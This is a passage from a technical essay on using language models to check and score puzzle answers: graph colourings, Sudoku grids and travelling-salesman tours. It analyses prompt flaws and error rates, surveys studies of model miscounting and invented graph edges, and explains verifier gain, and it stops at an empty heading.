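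A program could also compute the score from a list by counting the entries and applying the formula, so the judge can't make a mistake in a division or a cube root. A list is easier to check than a score. If the judge reports that vertices 2 and 3 clash, anyone can look up whether they share an edge and a colour, whereas checking a score of 88.9 means repeating the whole evaluation.

Listing errors also helps with repairs. Tang and colleagues varied how many errors Lyria could report per candidate, from none to nine, using Qwen2.5-7B on ten problems of each type. Reporting more errors raised the average score by 7 points for colourings and 4 for Sudoku, but had no clear effect on tours.

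These templates also have faults. The colouring template's example lists the errors "0,1,2" and "1,2,0". According to its explanation, the first means that vertices 0 and 1 both have colour 2, and the second means that vertices 1 and 2 both have colour 0. This would give vertex 1 two colours, which is impossible. The Sudoku example gives one cell for each conflict, although a repeated digit always involves at least two, so it is unclear whether the judge should list them all.

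Combining the two kinds of template causes a problem with the count of extra colours. Under the error template, the judge writes −1 if a colouring uses one colour fewer than allowed. In the scoring template's formula, −1 turns the deduction into a bonus, which the checker's formula does not give. On a nine-vertex graph with 18 edges and three allowed colours, the score of a two-colour candidate with six clashes would rise from 66.7 to 77.8.

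The greatest danger is that the judge skips an edge. If it lists only conflicts, a skipped edge looks the same as a valid one, and an empty list scores 100. The judge should therefore write a line for every edge, including the valid ones.

### A corrected prompt for graph colouring

The following prompt tells the model to list every edge, and a program computes the score. It uses the four-vertex graph from earlier, with three allowed colours.

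```
Check a proposed colouring of a graph.
Do not solve the puzzle or repair the colouring.

1. The candidate must be exactly 4 whole numbers, separated
   by commas. If it is not, write "malformed" and stop.
2. The numbers are the colours of vertices 0, 1, 2 and 3,
   in that order. Any whole number can stand for a colour.
3. Take the edges in the order given. For each one, write the
   edge, the colours of its two ends, and "same" or "different".
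4. End with two lines. On the first, write "clashes:" and the
   edges you marked "same", or "none". On the second, write
   "colours:" and how many different colours the candidate uses.

Edges: 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 2-3
Candidate: 0,1,2,2
```

The first instruction limits the format test to the number and type of entries. The second allows any whole number as a colour, so an extra colour no longer fails the format test, and a colouring numbered from 1 is not penalised. The program handles extra colours later, in one place.

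The prompt lists each edge once instead of showing a table of "y" and "n", which would contain every edge twice, once in the row of each vertex. A judge that reads the whole table might count two clashes as four and, with 18 edges, return a score of 77.8 instead of 88.9.

For the third instruction, a correct reply has four lines:

```
0-1: 0 1 different
0-2: 0 2 different
1-2: 1 2 different
2-3: 2 2 same
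```

It then ends with "clashes: 2-3" and "colours: 3". The program counts one clash among four edges and no extra colours, so the score is 75. A malformed candidate scores 0. The program can also check that the reply has one line for each edge and that the final list matches the lines marked "same". If the score is wrong, the lines show whether the judge miscopied a colour, compared two colours wrongly or left out an edge.

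Someone without a program can add a fifth instruction that gives the formula and asks for a final line beginning with "score:". It should state that the number of extra colours is never below 0 and that 0 and 100 are ordinary scores. A worked example helps with the second point. The candidate 0,1,2,3 has no clashes on this graph but scores exactly 0 because it gives every vertex its own colour.

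## Checking the format and counting violations

A judge that follows the corrected prompt for graph colouring writes one line per edge, such as "2-3: 2 2 same". For each line, it has to find two colours in the candidate, match them to the right vertices and compare them. Then it has to count the lines marked "same". A program does all this without error, but a language model does it by producing text and can make a mistake at any step.

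### From a list of colours to a count

The judge first splits the candidate into entries and matches each entry to a vertex by its position. A mistake here affects every later step. For example, 0,1,2,0 is a correct colouring of the four-vertex graph. A judge that skips the second entry gives vertex 1 the colour 2 and vertex 2 the colour 0, so it reports a clash between vertices 0 and 2 that doesn't exist. Numbering the vertices from 0 makes such mistakes easier to make, because the colour of vertex 7 is the eighth entry.

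Next, the judge looks up the edges. It can copy them one at a time from a list, but in a table of "y" and "n" it has to find the right row and count along it. Sudoku is difficult in a similar way. A row is a single line of text, but a column takes one digit from each of nine lines, and a box takes three digits from each of three lines. In graph colouring, comparing the colours of two vertices is easier than finding them. Finally, the judge has to keep a count of violations, or three separate counts for Sudoku rows, columns and boxes.

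### How small errors add up

If a judge checks each edge of a 24-edge graph correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it checks every edge correctly is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. At 95% per edge, the probability falls to 29%. To have a 99% chance of checking every edge correctly, the judge would need to be right on about 99.96% of edges.

| Accuracy per check | 24 checks | 100 checks | 243 checks |
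|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 79% | 37% | 9% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

The last column applies to a nine-by-nine Sudoku, because checking its 27 rows, columns and boxes means reading 243 digits. In a correct grid, misreading any one of them as another digit makes a row, column or box appear to repeat a digit.

If a colouring has one real clash among 24 edges and the judge is 99% accurate on each edge, it wrongly accepts the colouring less than 1% of the time but miscounts the clashes about 21% of the time. It also rejects about 21% of correct colourings, since one false clash is enough for a rejection.

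The errors also lower the best candidates' scores the most, because those candidates have the most clash-free edges that the judge can mistake for clashes. If a colouring has *c* clashes and the judge misjudges each of the 24 edges with probability *p*, it reports *c* + *p*(24 − 2*c*) clashes on average. At 95% accuracy, a perfect colouring appears to have 1.2 clashes and scores 95 instead of 100. A colouring with eight clashes appears to have 8.4 and scores 65 instead of 66.7.

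Real errors may not be independent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that followed up to 12 rules, and checked each rule with a program. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one about 41% of the time but obeyed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Treating the rules as independent, each with a 41% chance of success, gives less than 0.1%, which is far too low. Vasileva found that one failure had little to do with another within a single model, but the 41% average combines models and rules with very different success rates, and the stronger models produced many of the complete successes. A judge's own error rate on similar puzzles is therefore a better starting point for estimating its chance of a perfect count. Some errors also share a cause. In the writing task, a wrong number of sentences broke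 every rule that depended on it, much as one skipped entry shifts all the later colours in a list.

### GPT-4 as a judge of colourings

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports the most detailed test of a model checking colourings. They generated 100 planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), each with 10 to 17 vertices and about 24 edges, and made five colourings of each. They then asked GPT-4 whether each colouring was correct, meaning that it had no clashes and used as few colours as possible.

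| Colouring | Correct, out of 100 | Average clashes | Replies with an invented edge | Replies with a misread colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100 | 0 | 72 | 29 |
| Optimal, then one vertex given a neighbour's colour | 0 | 1.9 | 52 | 24 |
| Optimal, then an unnecessary colour added | 0 | 0 | 65 | 18 |
| Random | 0 | 7.4 | 26 | 10 |
| Produced earlier by GPT-4 | 18 | 2.4 | 41 | 26 |

GPT-4 accepted only 2 of the 100 optimal colourings. Across all 500 colourings, it accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones and 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its false negative rate was therefore 96%, and its false positive rate was 6.5%. It accepted a smaller share of the correct colourings (4.2%) than of the wrong ones.

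Of the 30 colourings that GPT-4 accepted, five (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of all 500. The verifier gain was thus about −7 percentage points. Thirty random picks would contain about seven correct colourings, so GPT-4's five could easily be bad luck. The result shows that GPT-4's approval carried no useful information, but not that it was worse than chance. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 362 of the 500 colourings, while a judge that rejected everything would have been right on 382.

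GPT-4 most often picked two vertices of the same colour and wrongly claimed that an edge joined them. Less often, it picked a real edge and gave one of its ends the wrong colour. It occasionally reversed the rule and objected that two vertices of the same colour were *not* connected. Any fault it reported in a correct colouring was necessarily false. It invented fewer faults in the random colourings, probably because they had so many real clashes that a guess was more likely to be right.

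Two features of the test made it harder to accept a colouring correctly. The 100 colourings with an unnecessary colour had no clashes but counted as wrong, so a judge that looked only for clashes would have wrongly accepted them. The printed prompt also told GPT-4 to confirm a correct colouring with a fixed phrase and nothing else, which ruled out listing the edges first. In one published reply, GPT-4 ignored this instruction and went through the graph vertex by vertex before accepting the colouring. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done if the prompt had always required that check.

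Stechly and colleagues also print a full sequence in which GPT-4 criticised and revised its own colourings of a graph with 17 edges. Comparing its first four critiques with the graph gives these counts:

| Colouring | Real clashes | Clashes GPT-4 reported | Reported and real | Invented edge | Misread colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
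| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 reported 13 clashes, of which only four were real, and missed four others. A program that converted its lists into scores would give the first colouring 88 and the second 82. The true scores are 82 and 94, so the worse colouring would have ranked first. These are four replies about one graph, but they show that a plausible count can come from the wrong edges. GPT-4's count for the first colouring was off by only one, even though half of the clashes it listed were not real.

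### What the false clashes did to self-correction

GPT-4 coloured 16% of the graphs correctly when it had one attempt at each. Stechly and colleagues then let it criticise and revise its work for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if it accepted a colouring. Only one of the 100 final answers was correct.

GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but never identified one as correct. For 39 of them, it reported clashes that did not exist and moved on to a different colouring. For the other graph, the correct colouring came after the last critique, so GPT-4 never checked it. It judged a colouring correct for only four graphs, and all four colourings were wrong.

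Using an external checker to decide when to stop raised the success rate to nearly 40%. It made little difference whether GPT-4 received a list of every clash, a single clash or only an instruction to try again. Drawing 15 separate answers and using the checker to find a correct one also gave 40%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more attempts and a reliable way to recognise success.

GPT-4 did respond to the content of criticism about individual edges. It properly recoloured an edge 94% of the time when the feedback correctly identified a clash there. When Stechly and colleagues deliberately reported a clash on a valid edge, GPT-4 also changed the colouring to satisfy the complaint 94% of the time. A false clash in a judge's report can therefore change the next candidate.

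### Invented edges in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, make this mistake much less often, but those from early 2025 still made it. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six of them graphs with eight vertices and asked for a four-colouring or a statement that none existed. The prompt listed every edge. They used 500 graphs and two wordings, one about vertices and one about friends who refuse to wear the same colour shirt, and ran each version five times.

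Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the colourable graphs with the plain wording and more than 20% with the wording about friends. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors in 2,500 attempts with the plain wording and two errors with the wording about friends. It made far fewer errors at higher reasoning settings.

In most errors, the models declared a colourable graph impossible to colour, and their reasoning often mentioned edges that were not in the prompt. For DeepSeek-R1 with the plain wording, 33 of the 39 false claims of impossibility would have been right if the invented edges had existed. For Grok 3 Mini at its low setting, this was true of only 17 of 143, so invented edges can't explain most of its false claims.

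The models tended to invent edges between the highest-numbered vertices, especially between 6 and 7. To test whether this caused errors, Heyman and Zylberberg built 400 colourable graphs that lacked the edge 6–7 and would be impossible to colour if it were added. Nearly every model had a higher error rate on these graphs than on ordinary graphs or on other graphs with the same numbers of edges. This is stronger evidence than the written reasoning alone, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A model used as a judge therefore risks rejecting a correct colouring in which the last two vertices share a colour and have no edge between them.

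These models were solving puzzles rather than judging candidates. A solver returns to the edges many times while it tries different colours, and each time it could get one wrong. A judge that copies each edge from the prompt once, in order, should have fewer chances to do so. Heyman and Zylberberg also didn't look for edges that the models left out, the error that would make a judge miss a clash. Their results show that longer reasoning doesn't eliminate invented edges, but don't give an error rate for judging.

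### Reading tables and grids

Recent models can read tables smaller than Lyria's nine-by-nine ones almost perfectly. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on five-by-five tables of numbers. Two of the tasks were to add up the diagonal (the first number of the first row, the second of the second row and so on) and to turn rows into columns. The models made one mistake in 400 answers. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a nine-by-nine table has more than three times as many entries and a judge must combine what it reads there with a separate list of colours.

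Questions about a whole graph are harder than reading one entry. *Visualization Biases MLLM's Decision Making in Network Data Tasks* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a network has a bridge, an edge whose removal splits the network in two. When given the network as a text table, a GPT model tended to answer that there was no bridge, while a Qwen model tended to answer that there was one. When given the same table as an image, both usually answered that there was a bridge. A judge that answers straight away may therefore favour one answer regardless of the table's entries. Asking about each edge separately reduces this risk.

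*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as grids get larger. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last with and without extended reasoning, and ran each setting ten times. In one task, the model had to say which quarter of a text grid contained an X. The grids ranged from two-by-two to 300-by-300, and the table shows accuracy on the five smallest and five largest.

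| Model | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 98% | 58% |

The models usually chose the right quarter for the position they assigned to the X. Their errors came from misreading that position, especially on large grids. When asked for the exact coordinates of the X after a reflection, all four models scored 0% on the largest grids, and GPT-4.1 scored only 14% on the smallest.

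A Sudoku grid is close to the small end of this range, so the collapse on huge grids is weak evidence about Sudoku. In a more relevant task, the models had to find a word hidden in a grid of letters. They did best when the word ran from left to right and worst when it ran vertically. A Sudoku judge could likewise find repeats in rows more reliably than in columns. Copying each column out as a line before checking it would make checking columns like checking rows, but the judge might make mistakes in the copying. A program can avoid that risk by writing the columns and boxes into the prompt.

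### Counting entries and finding positions

For a ten-city tour, a format check has to tell eleven entries from ten or twelve. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven downloadable models, released in 2024 and early 2025, how many items a list contained. The lists had 3 to 15 items, and most of the models had to reply with only a number. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models in Lyria, gave these results on 20 lists of each length:

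| Items in the list | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Random strings of letters and digits | 90% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

For lists of eleven common words, the model usually answered 12, and it did far better with twelve items than with eleven. If each extra item carried the same small risk of error, accuracy would decline steadily instead. Among other models, Llama 3.1-70B usually gave too low a number, while OLMo 2-32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues could usually recover the true count from a model's internal activity even when its answer was wrong, so the failure seems to come late, when the model turns the count into a number.

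When the prompt had the models list the items before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B were right 98% to 100% of the time, and OLMo 2-32B did almost as well. This supports prompts that require one line per edge before the total.

Newer models count short lists well even without this help. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models three worked examples, then asked for the length of a list of up to 20 items. Qwen3.5 was 96% accurate with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 100% accurate with 9 billion. The same models were much worse at finding an item by its position. In a list of 20 letters, the larger model found the letter at a given position 84% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16% when it was counted from the end. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer immediately, it got the second-to-last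 of four letters wrong 27% of the time.

Reasoning briefly before answering helped the larger models but gave the smallest little or no improvement. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94% across four tasks of this kind. Even 94% per lookup would be too low for a judge that needs two colours for each of 24 edges, but checking a colouring mostly requires looking up positions counted from the start, which are the easiest.

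A program can also label the entries in the prompt, writing "vertex 7: colour 2" instead of a bare list, so that the judge doesn't have to count positions. Labels don't always prevent errors, since GPT-4 misread colours in the 2023 study even though the colourings were labelled.

Models also make errors when they keep several counts at once. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a paragraph but did considerably worse when counting several words together. This suggests that a model checking a Sudoku grid should finish all the rows before starting on the columns, instead of updating separate totals for rows, columns and boxes as it moves through the grid.

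### Format checking by itself

Researchers have rarely measured format checking separately for these puzzles. Most experiments record only a single verdict or score, which doesn't show whether a judge rejected a candidate for a missing entry or for a clash that doesn't exist. Format faults are fairly common. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists grids of the wrong size, digits outside the permitted range and altered clues among the errors in models' Sudoku answers. It finds them with a program that checks the format and the clues before checking for repeated digits.

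The closest measurement comes from another field. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on argument graphs, which record how the statements in a text support or attack one another. They took 112 correct graphs of three to ten statements each and introduced one fault at a time. Three of the four kinds of fault resemble those in a puzzle candidate. A missing field is like a missing entry, a duplicate identifier is like a repeated city, and a reference to a nonexistent statement is like a city number outside the list. The fourth was a circular chain of support.

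Gemini checked every graph three times. It found all the duplicates and false references every time, and it found 96% of the missing fields and 97% of the circular chains at least once. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). A checking program missed no faults and flagged no correct graphs. It took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for Gemini.

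A false alarm rate of 9.8% matters most when malformed candidates are rare. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are malformed, a judge that catches all 50 will also reject about 93 well-formed ones, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections will be wrong. Wrongly rejected candidates usually score 0, as malformed ones do.

Many of the false alarms involved a convention that the prompt had explained. Gemini flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an exception (a statement that blocks an argument) and 5.6% of those without one. It sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument. A judge could similarly misapply the conventions of puzzle formats, such as numbering vertices from 0 or repeating the first city at the end of a tour.

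Judges can also miss format faults when the content looks right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.5-27B had to check that a table row contained certain fields. Required fields were missing, but the model passed the row because it gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion. This is one selected example, so it can't show how often the error occurs.

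Neither a program nor a model can enforce a format rule that nobody has stated. When Bąba and Chudziak had Gemini fill in graphs, it always used a permitted value in fields that had a fixed list of them. Another field was supposed to name a standard type of argument, but the format accepted any text, and in 24 of the 112 graphs Gemini entered something that was not a recognised type. The checking program accepted these entries because it had no list to compare them with.

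## Scoring a tour when the shortest route is unknown

A judge can score a Sudoku grid or a graph colouring by checking it against the puzzle's rules. A tour's score also depends on the length of the shortest possible tour, which appears in neither the distance table nor the candidate.

Tang and colleagues found the length of the shortest tour for their checker by trying every tour, but their scoring prompt relies on the model to work it out. The prompt defines the optimum as "the sum of the shortest distances of the path" and tells the model to try its best to think of it. Trying all 181,440 tours in writing would mean looking up about 1.8 million distances, so the model has to estimate. The template for listing errors asks for the excess over the optimum, so a program that computed the score from that list would still rely on the model's estimate.

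### How a wrong optimum changes the score

Suppose a complete tour is 360 km long and the shortest is 300 km. The tour is 20% too long, and the formula subtracts a third of that percentage from 100, giving a score of 93.3. The table shows what happens if the judge gets one of the two lengths wrong. A lower bound is a length that no tour can be shorter than, though even the shortest tour may be longer.

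| What the judge does | Tour length used | Shortest length used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 360 | 300 | 93.3 |
| Assumes that the tour is the shortest | 360 | 360 | 100 |
| Uses a lower bound as the optimum | 360 | 240 | 83.3 |
| Adds 30 km too much | 390 | 300 | 90.0 |
| Adds 30 km too little | 330 | 300 | 96.7 |

The addition slip lowers this score less, but it can affect a ranking more. A judge that uses 240 km for every candidate gives scores that are too low but keeps complete tours in the right order. A 380 km tour drops from 91.1 to 80.6 and still ranks behind the 360 km tour. If the judge instead adds 30 km too much to the 360 km tour alone, that tour scores 90.0 and falls behind the 380 km tour.

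A judge that is given one tour at a time may also use a different estimate of the shortest length each time. If it uses 240 km for the 360 km tour and 380 km for the 380 km tour, the longer tour scores 100 and the shorter one 83.3.

Even a consistent lower bound can rank an incomplete route above a complete one. A 290 km route that skips one of ten cities scores 90 whether the judge uses the true optimum of 300 km or a lower bound of 240 km, because the missing city determines its score. The complete 360 km tour scores higher than that route when the judge uses the true optimum, but lower when it uses the lower bound.

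### How the prompt suggests a lower bound

"The sum of the shortest distances" can naturally be read as the sum of the distances from each city to its nearest neighbour. Every tour leaves each city once, and that leg can't be shorter than the distance to the nearest city, so the sum is a lower bound on the length of any tour. In the four-city rectangle with sides of 3 km and 4 km, the sum is 12 km and the shortest tour is 14 km, so a judge that used this sum would give that tour a score of 94.4.

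*Step-Opt* (2025) describes a real case of a lower bound mistaken for the optimum. An entry in MAMO, a set of optimisation problems, asks for the cheapest round trip through four cities with these travel costs:

| Cities | 1–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 11 | 13 | 14 | 52 | 87 | 89 |

The entry gave the answer as 50, which is the total length of two separate loops, one between cities 1 and 4 and the other between cities 2 and 3. The shortest single tour is 1,3,2,4,1, with a length of 127. A judge that used 50 as the shortest length would give this optimal tour a score of 48.7. The nearest-neighbour sum is almost the same, at 49.

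These costs are unusually uneven. Going directly from city 1 to city 2 costs 52, but going through city 4 costs only 24. That can't happen with the straight-line distances in Lyria's puzzles, so the error should usually be smaller in those puzzles.

### Adding up the legs

To find the length of a ten-city tour, the judge has to look up ten distances and add them. The closest evidence on this skill comes from an experiment that didn't involve tours. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The models then had to look up a sequence of words and add their numbers.

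Even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words when they had to answer directly. A judge of that generation would therefore probably fail on a ten-city tour if the prompt allowed only a final number. Models that reasoned before answering did far better. The table gives the longest sequence each model added correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives its estimated accuracy on ten numbers, assuming each step has the same independent risk of error.

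| Model | Longest sequence | Estimated accuracy on ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 98.2% |

Tour lengths are somewhat harder to add up. The judge has to look up each distance by row and column, and the distances are rarely whole numbers because Lyria positions its cities at random. Even so, a reasoning model from 2025 should add up most ten-city tours correctly. Trying every tour to find the optimum, however, would take more than 800 times as many steps as GPT-5 could manage.

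Sinha and colleagues also found that models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both. A prompt should therefore ask the model to list every leg before giving the total. Models that did not reason first also made more mistakes when the researchers had inserted wrong answers earlier in the conversation. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Anyone scoring many tours with a non-reasoning model should start a new conversation for each tour.

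### Missing and repeated cities

A tour's length only matters if the tour is complete. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) accepts both 1,2,3,4 and 1,2,3,4,1 as the same round trip, because models often repeat the first city at the end. It rejects 1,1,1,1,1, which has the right number of entries but visits only one city. A judge therefore has to check which cities appear as well as count the entries.

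In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo plan routes, with an automatic check that sent any violations back to the model. Over 800 runs, the share of valid routes rose from 85.6% without the check to 95.4% with it. With more than 15 to 20 cities, most of the models they tried often omitted or repeated cities. The check still detected these errors, but the models could not reliably correct them.

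This is only weak evidence that a language model can find the faults itself. The model had to check its own work only on unfamiliar kinds of problem. For familiar ones, the system could test the rules as mathematical inequalities. Shim and Wei also don't report how often the check rejected a valid route.

An example in *VeriSimpl* (2026) may test only whether a model can spot a missing city, although it appears to test route arithmetic. The researchers gave their model the shortest tour of seven cities with one stop hidden (1,6,2,?,4,3,5,1) and told it that the total length was 153. The model correctly identified the stop as city 7, and its written reasoning referred to the distances. But 7 was the only number from 1 to 7 missing from the tour, so the model could have found it without adding any distances.

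### Telling the shortest tour from a slightly longer one

A model judging a tour might estimate the shortest route by solving the puzzle itself, but models often find a valid answer that is not the best. *GraphArena* (2024) tested ten models on six hard graph problems, including tours. Across all six, GPT-4o gave a valid answer to 53% of the larger problems (10 to 20 cities for tours) and the best answer to only 6%. Its rates for tours alone may differ.

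In *ItinBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, older models produced routes about 20% longer than optimised ones, while newer models such as o1 produced routes about 7% longer. If a judge's own best tour is 7% too long, it will use 321 km instead of 300 km as the shortest length and score the 360 km tour 96.0. If its best tour is 20% too long, it will score the 360 km tour 100. The prompt caps scores at 100, so every complete tour no longer than the judge's own would get full marks. The models of late 2026 may find the shortest ten-city tour much more often, but these results can't show how often.

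Good tours can be very close in length. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) tested a specially trained model on five standard puzzles with 51 to 76 cities. One of the model's tours matched the optimum, and the other four were 2.0% to 4.5% longer than the optimum. On Lyria's scale, all five would score between 98.5 and 100. A judge needs a very accurate estimate of the optimum to distinguish the shortest tour from one that is 2% longer. An estimate that is 2% too high would give both tours a score of 100, while one that is even slightly too low would put both below 100.

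The effect of a wrong optimum depends on the scoring formula. In *NPG-Muse*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 2 for the shortest tour and at most 0.5 for any longer one. A slightly wrong optimum could therefore reduce a perfect tour's reward by three-quarters. They avoided this by computing exact answers for small puzzles, with four to nine cities per tour.

A model can also judge a tour from a drawing. In *Visual Reasoning and Multi-Agent Approach in Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)* (2024), GPT-4o scored pictures of seven tours at a time without calculating any distances. It was instructed to prefer tours that missed few cities, had few crossing lines and were easy to follow. With straight-line distances, uncrossing two legs makes a tour shorter, so it is reasonable to give tours with crossings a lower score. In the rectangle, both longer tours use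 the crossing diagonals.

But a tour without crossings may not be the shortest. If we add a fifth city at the centre of the rectangle, a tour can visit it between two corners 3 km apart or between two corners 4 km apart. The first tour is 16 km long and the second is 15 km, and neither has any crossings. The method with the visual scorer found better routes than single attempts by GPT-4o on most sizes tested, but it also generated many more candidates, so the improvement does not show that the scores were accurate.

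### Supplying the optimum

For small puzzles, a program can find the optimum and put it in the prompt, so the judge only has to check the cities, add the legs and apply the formula. Dynamic programming finds the optimum without trying every tour. For each group of cities and each possible last stop, it keeps only the shortest route that visits the group and ends at that stop. With 20 cities, this takes roughly 400 million steps, whereas there are about 60 million billion possible tours. In *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025), a language model designed a program of this kind that solved tours of up to 20 cities. *Large Language Models as Particle Swarm Optimizers* (2025) used the exact solver Concorde to find the optimum for up to 30 cities.

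### Targets that don't need the optimum

If nobody has computed the optimum, the judge can measure something else. Suppose that the best tour found so far is 330 km, a proven lower bound is 240 km, and the driver can travel at most 350 km. The 360 km tour then gives these results:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Validity and raw length | Complete, 360 km |
| Comparison with the best tour so far | 9% longer |
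| Comparison with the lower bound | At most 50% longer than the optimum |
| Length limit | Fails |

Length alone is enough to rank complete tours of the same cities. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for tours of 30 and 60 cities, scoring a valid tour as 1 divided by its length and an invalid one as 0. Averaging these scores across puzzles would be misleading, because a 360 km tour may be excellent for one set of cities and poor for another.

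**The best tour so far** can serve as a reference for judging a new tour's length. Zhang and colleagues counted a breakthrough whenever a new candidate beat the best earlier one. Shim and Wei asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the cost of each new route with those of earlier routes. On ordinary tours, this process lowered the average cost from 288 to 273, but it could not show how much further the cost could fall. The reference also changes whenever the search finds a better tour, so old scores need recalculating. If the score is the best length divided by the candidate's length, multiplied by 100, the 360 km tour scores 91.7 against a best of 330 km, but 86.1 once the search finds a 310 km tour.

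When the shortest route is unknown, a program can score a candidate against a fixed reference tour. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tours of 45 to 55 cities. They gave invalid tours 0 and scored each valid tour by dividing the reference tour's length by the candidate's. Their program built the reference by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited city, starting from several cities, and then replacing pairs of legs whenever that shortened the tour. This method is quick but doesn't guarantee the shortest tour, so a candidate can be shorter than the reference and score above 1.

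A lower bound on the length of the shortest tour limits how far a given tour can be from the optimum. Adding the two shortest distances at every city and halving the total gives a better bound than the nearest-neighbour sum. This bound is valid because a tour has two legs at each city, and halving corrects for counting each leg twice. For the MAMO puzzle, it raises the bound from 49 to 107.5, much closer to the shortest tour's length of 127. For the rectangle, it gives 14 km, which proves that the 14 km tour is the shortest.

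A lower bound and the best tour found so far give a range for the score. In the example, the optimum must be between 240 km and 330 km, so the 360 km tour's true score is between 83.3 and 97.0. A judge could report that range instead of guessing one number.

With a **length limit**, the judge can pass or fail a tour. It checks that the tour is complete, adds up the legs and compares the total with the limit. This suits a driver with a fixed range, who may not care whether a shorter tour exists. An addition error changes the result only when the tour's length is close to the limit. If the judge's total is 30 km too low, it will wrongly accept the 360 km tour but still reject one of 400 km.

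## How often the accept-or-reject verdict is right

Judging a tour becomes a yes-or-no question when there is a limit on its length. Many experiments on puzzle judging use only yes-or-no verdicts.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a judge, because a judge that rejects everything scores well when most candidates are wrong. A user mostly needs to know how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct.

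### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, answer this with a measure called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, minus the share of all candidates that are correct. Let *s* be the share of all candidates that are correct, *t* the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and *f* its false positive rate. Then:

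share of accepted candidates that are correct = *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

verifier gain = *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*) − *s*

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 90 of those and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted candidates are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 9 of those and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted candidates are correct.

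| Correct among all candidates | Correct among accepted candidates | Verifier gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

This judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time in every row. The gain is small at the bottom of the table because few candidates are wrong. It is also small at the top, where wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones, because the tenth that the judge wrongly accepts is still a large number.

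When correct candidates are rare, the share of accepted candidates that are correct depends mainly on the false positive rate. In the 1% row, that share is 8%. Accepting every correct candidate would raise it to only 9%, while halving the false positive rate to 5% would raise it to 15%.

Verifier gain is the predicted improvement from drawing candidates until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction by pairing 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as judges. Each solver had up to ten attempts at a problem, and if the judge accepted none, the last attempt counted. The predicted gains matched the actual ones more closely with ten attempts than with three. The measure doesn't account for the number of attempts needed, so a judge that rejects almost everything can have a high gain but require too many attempts to be practical.

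### GPT-4's error rates

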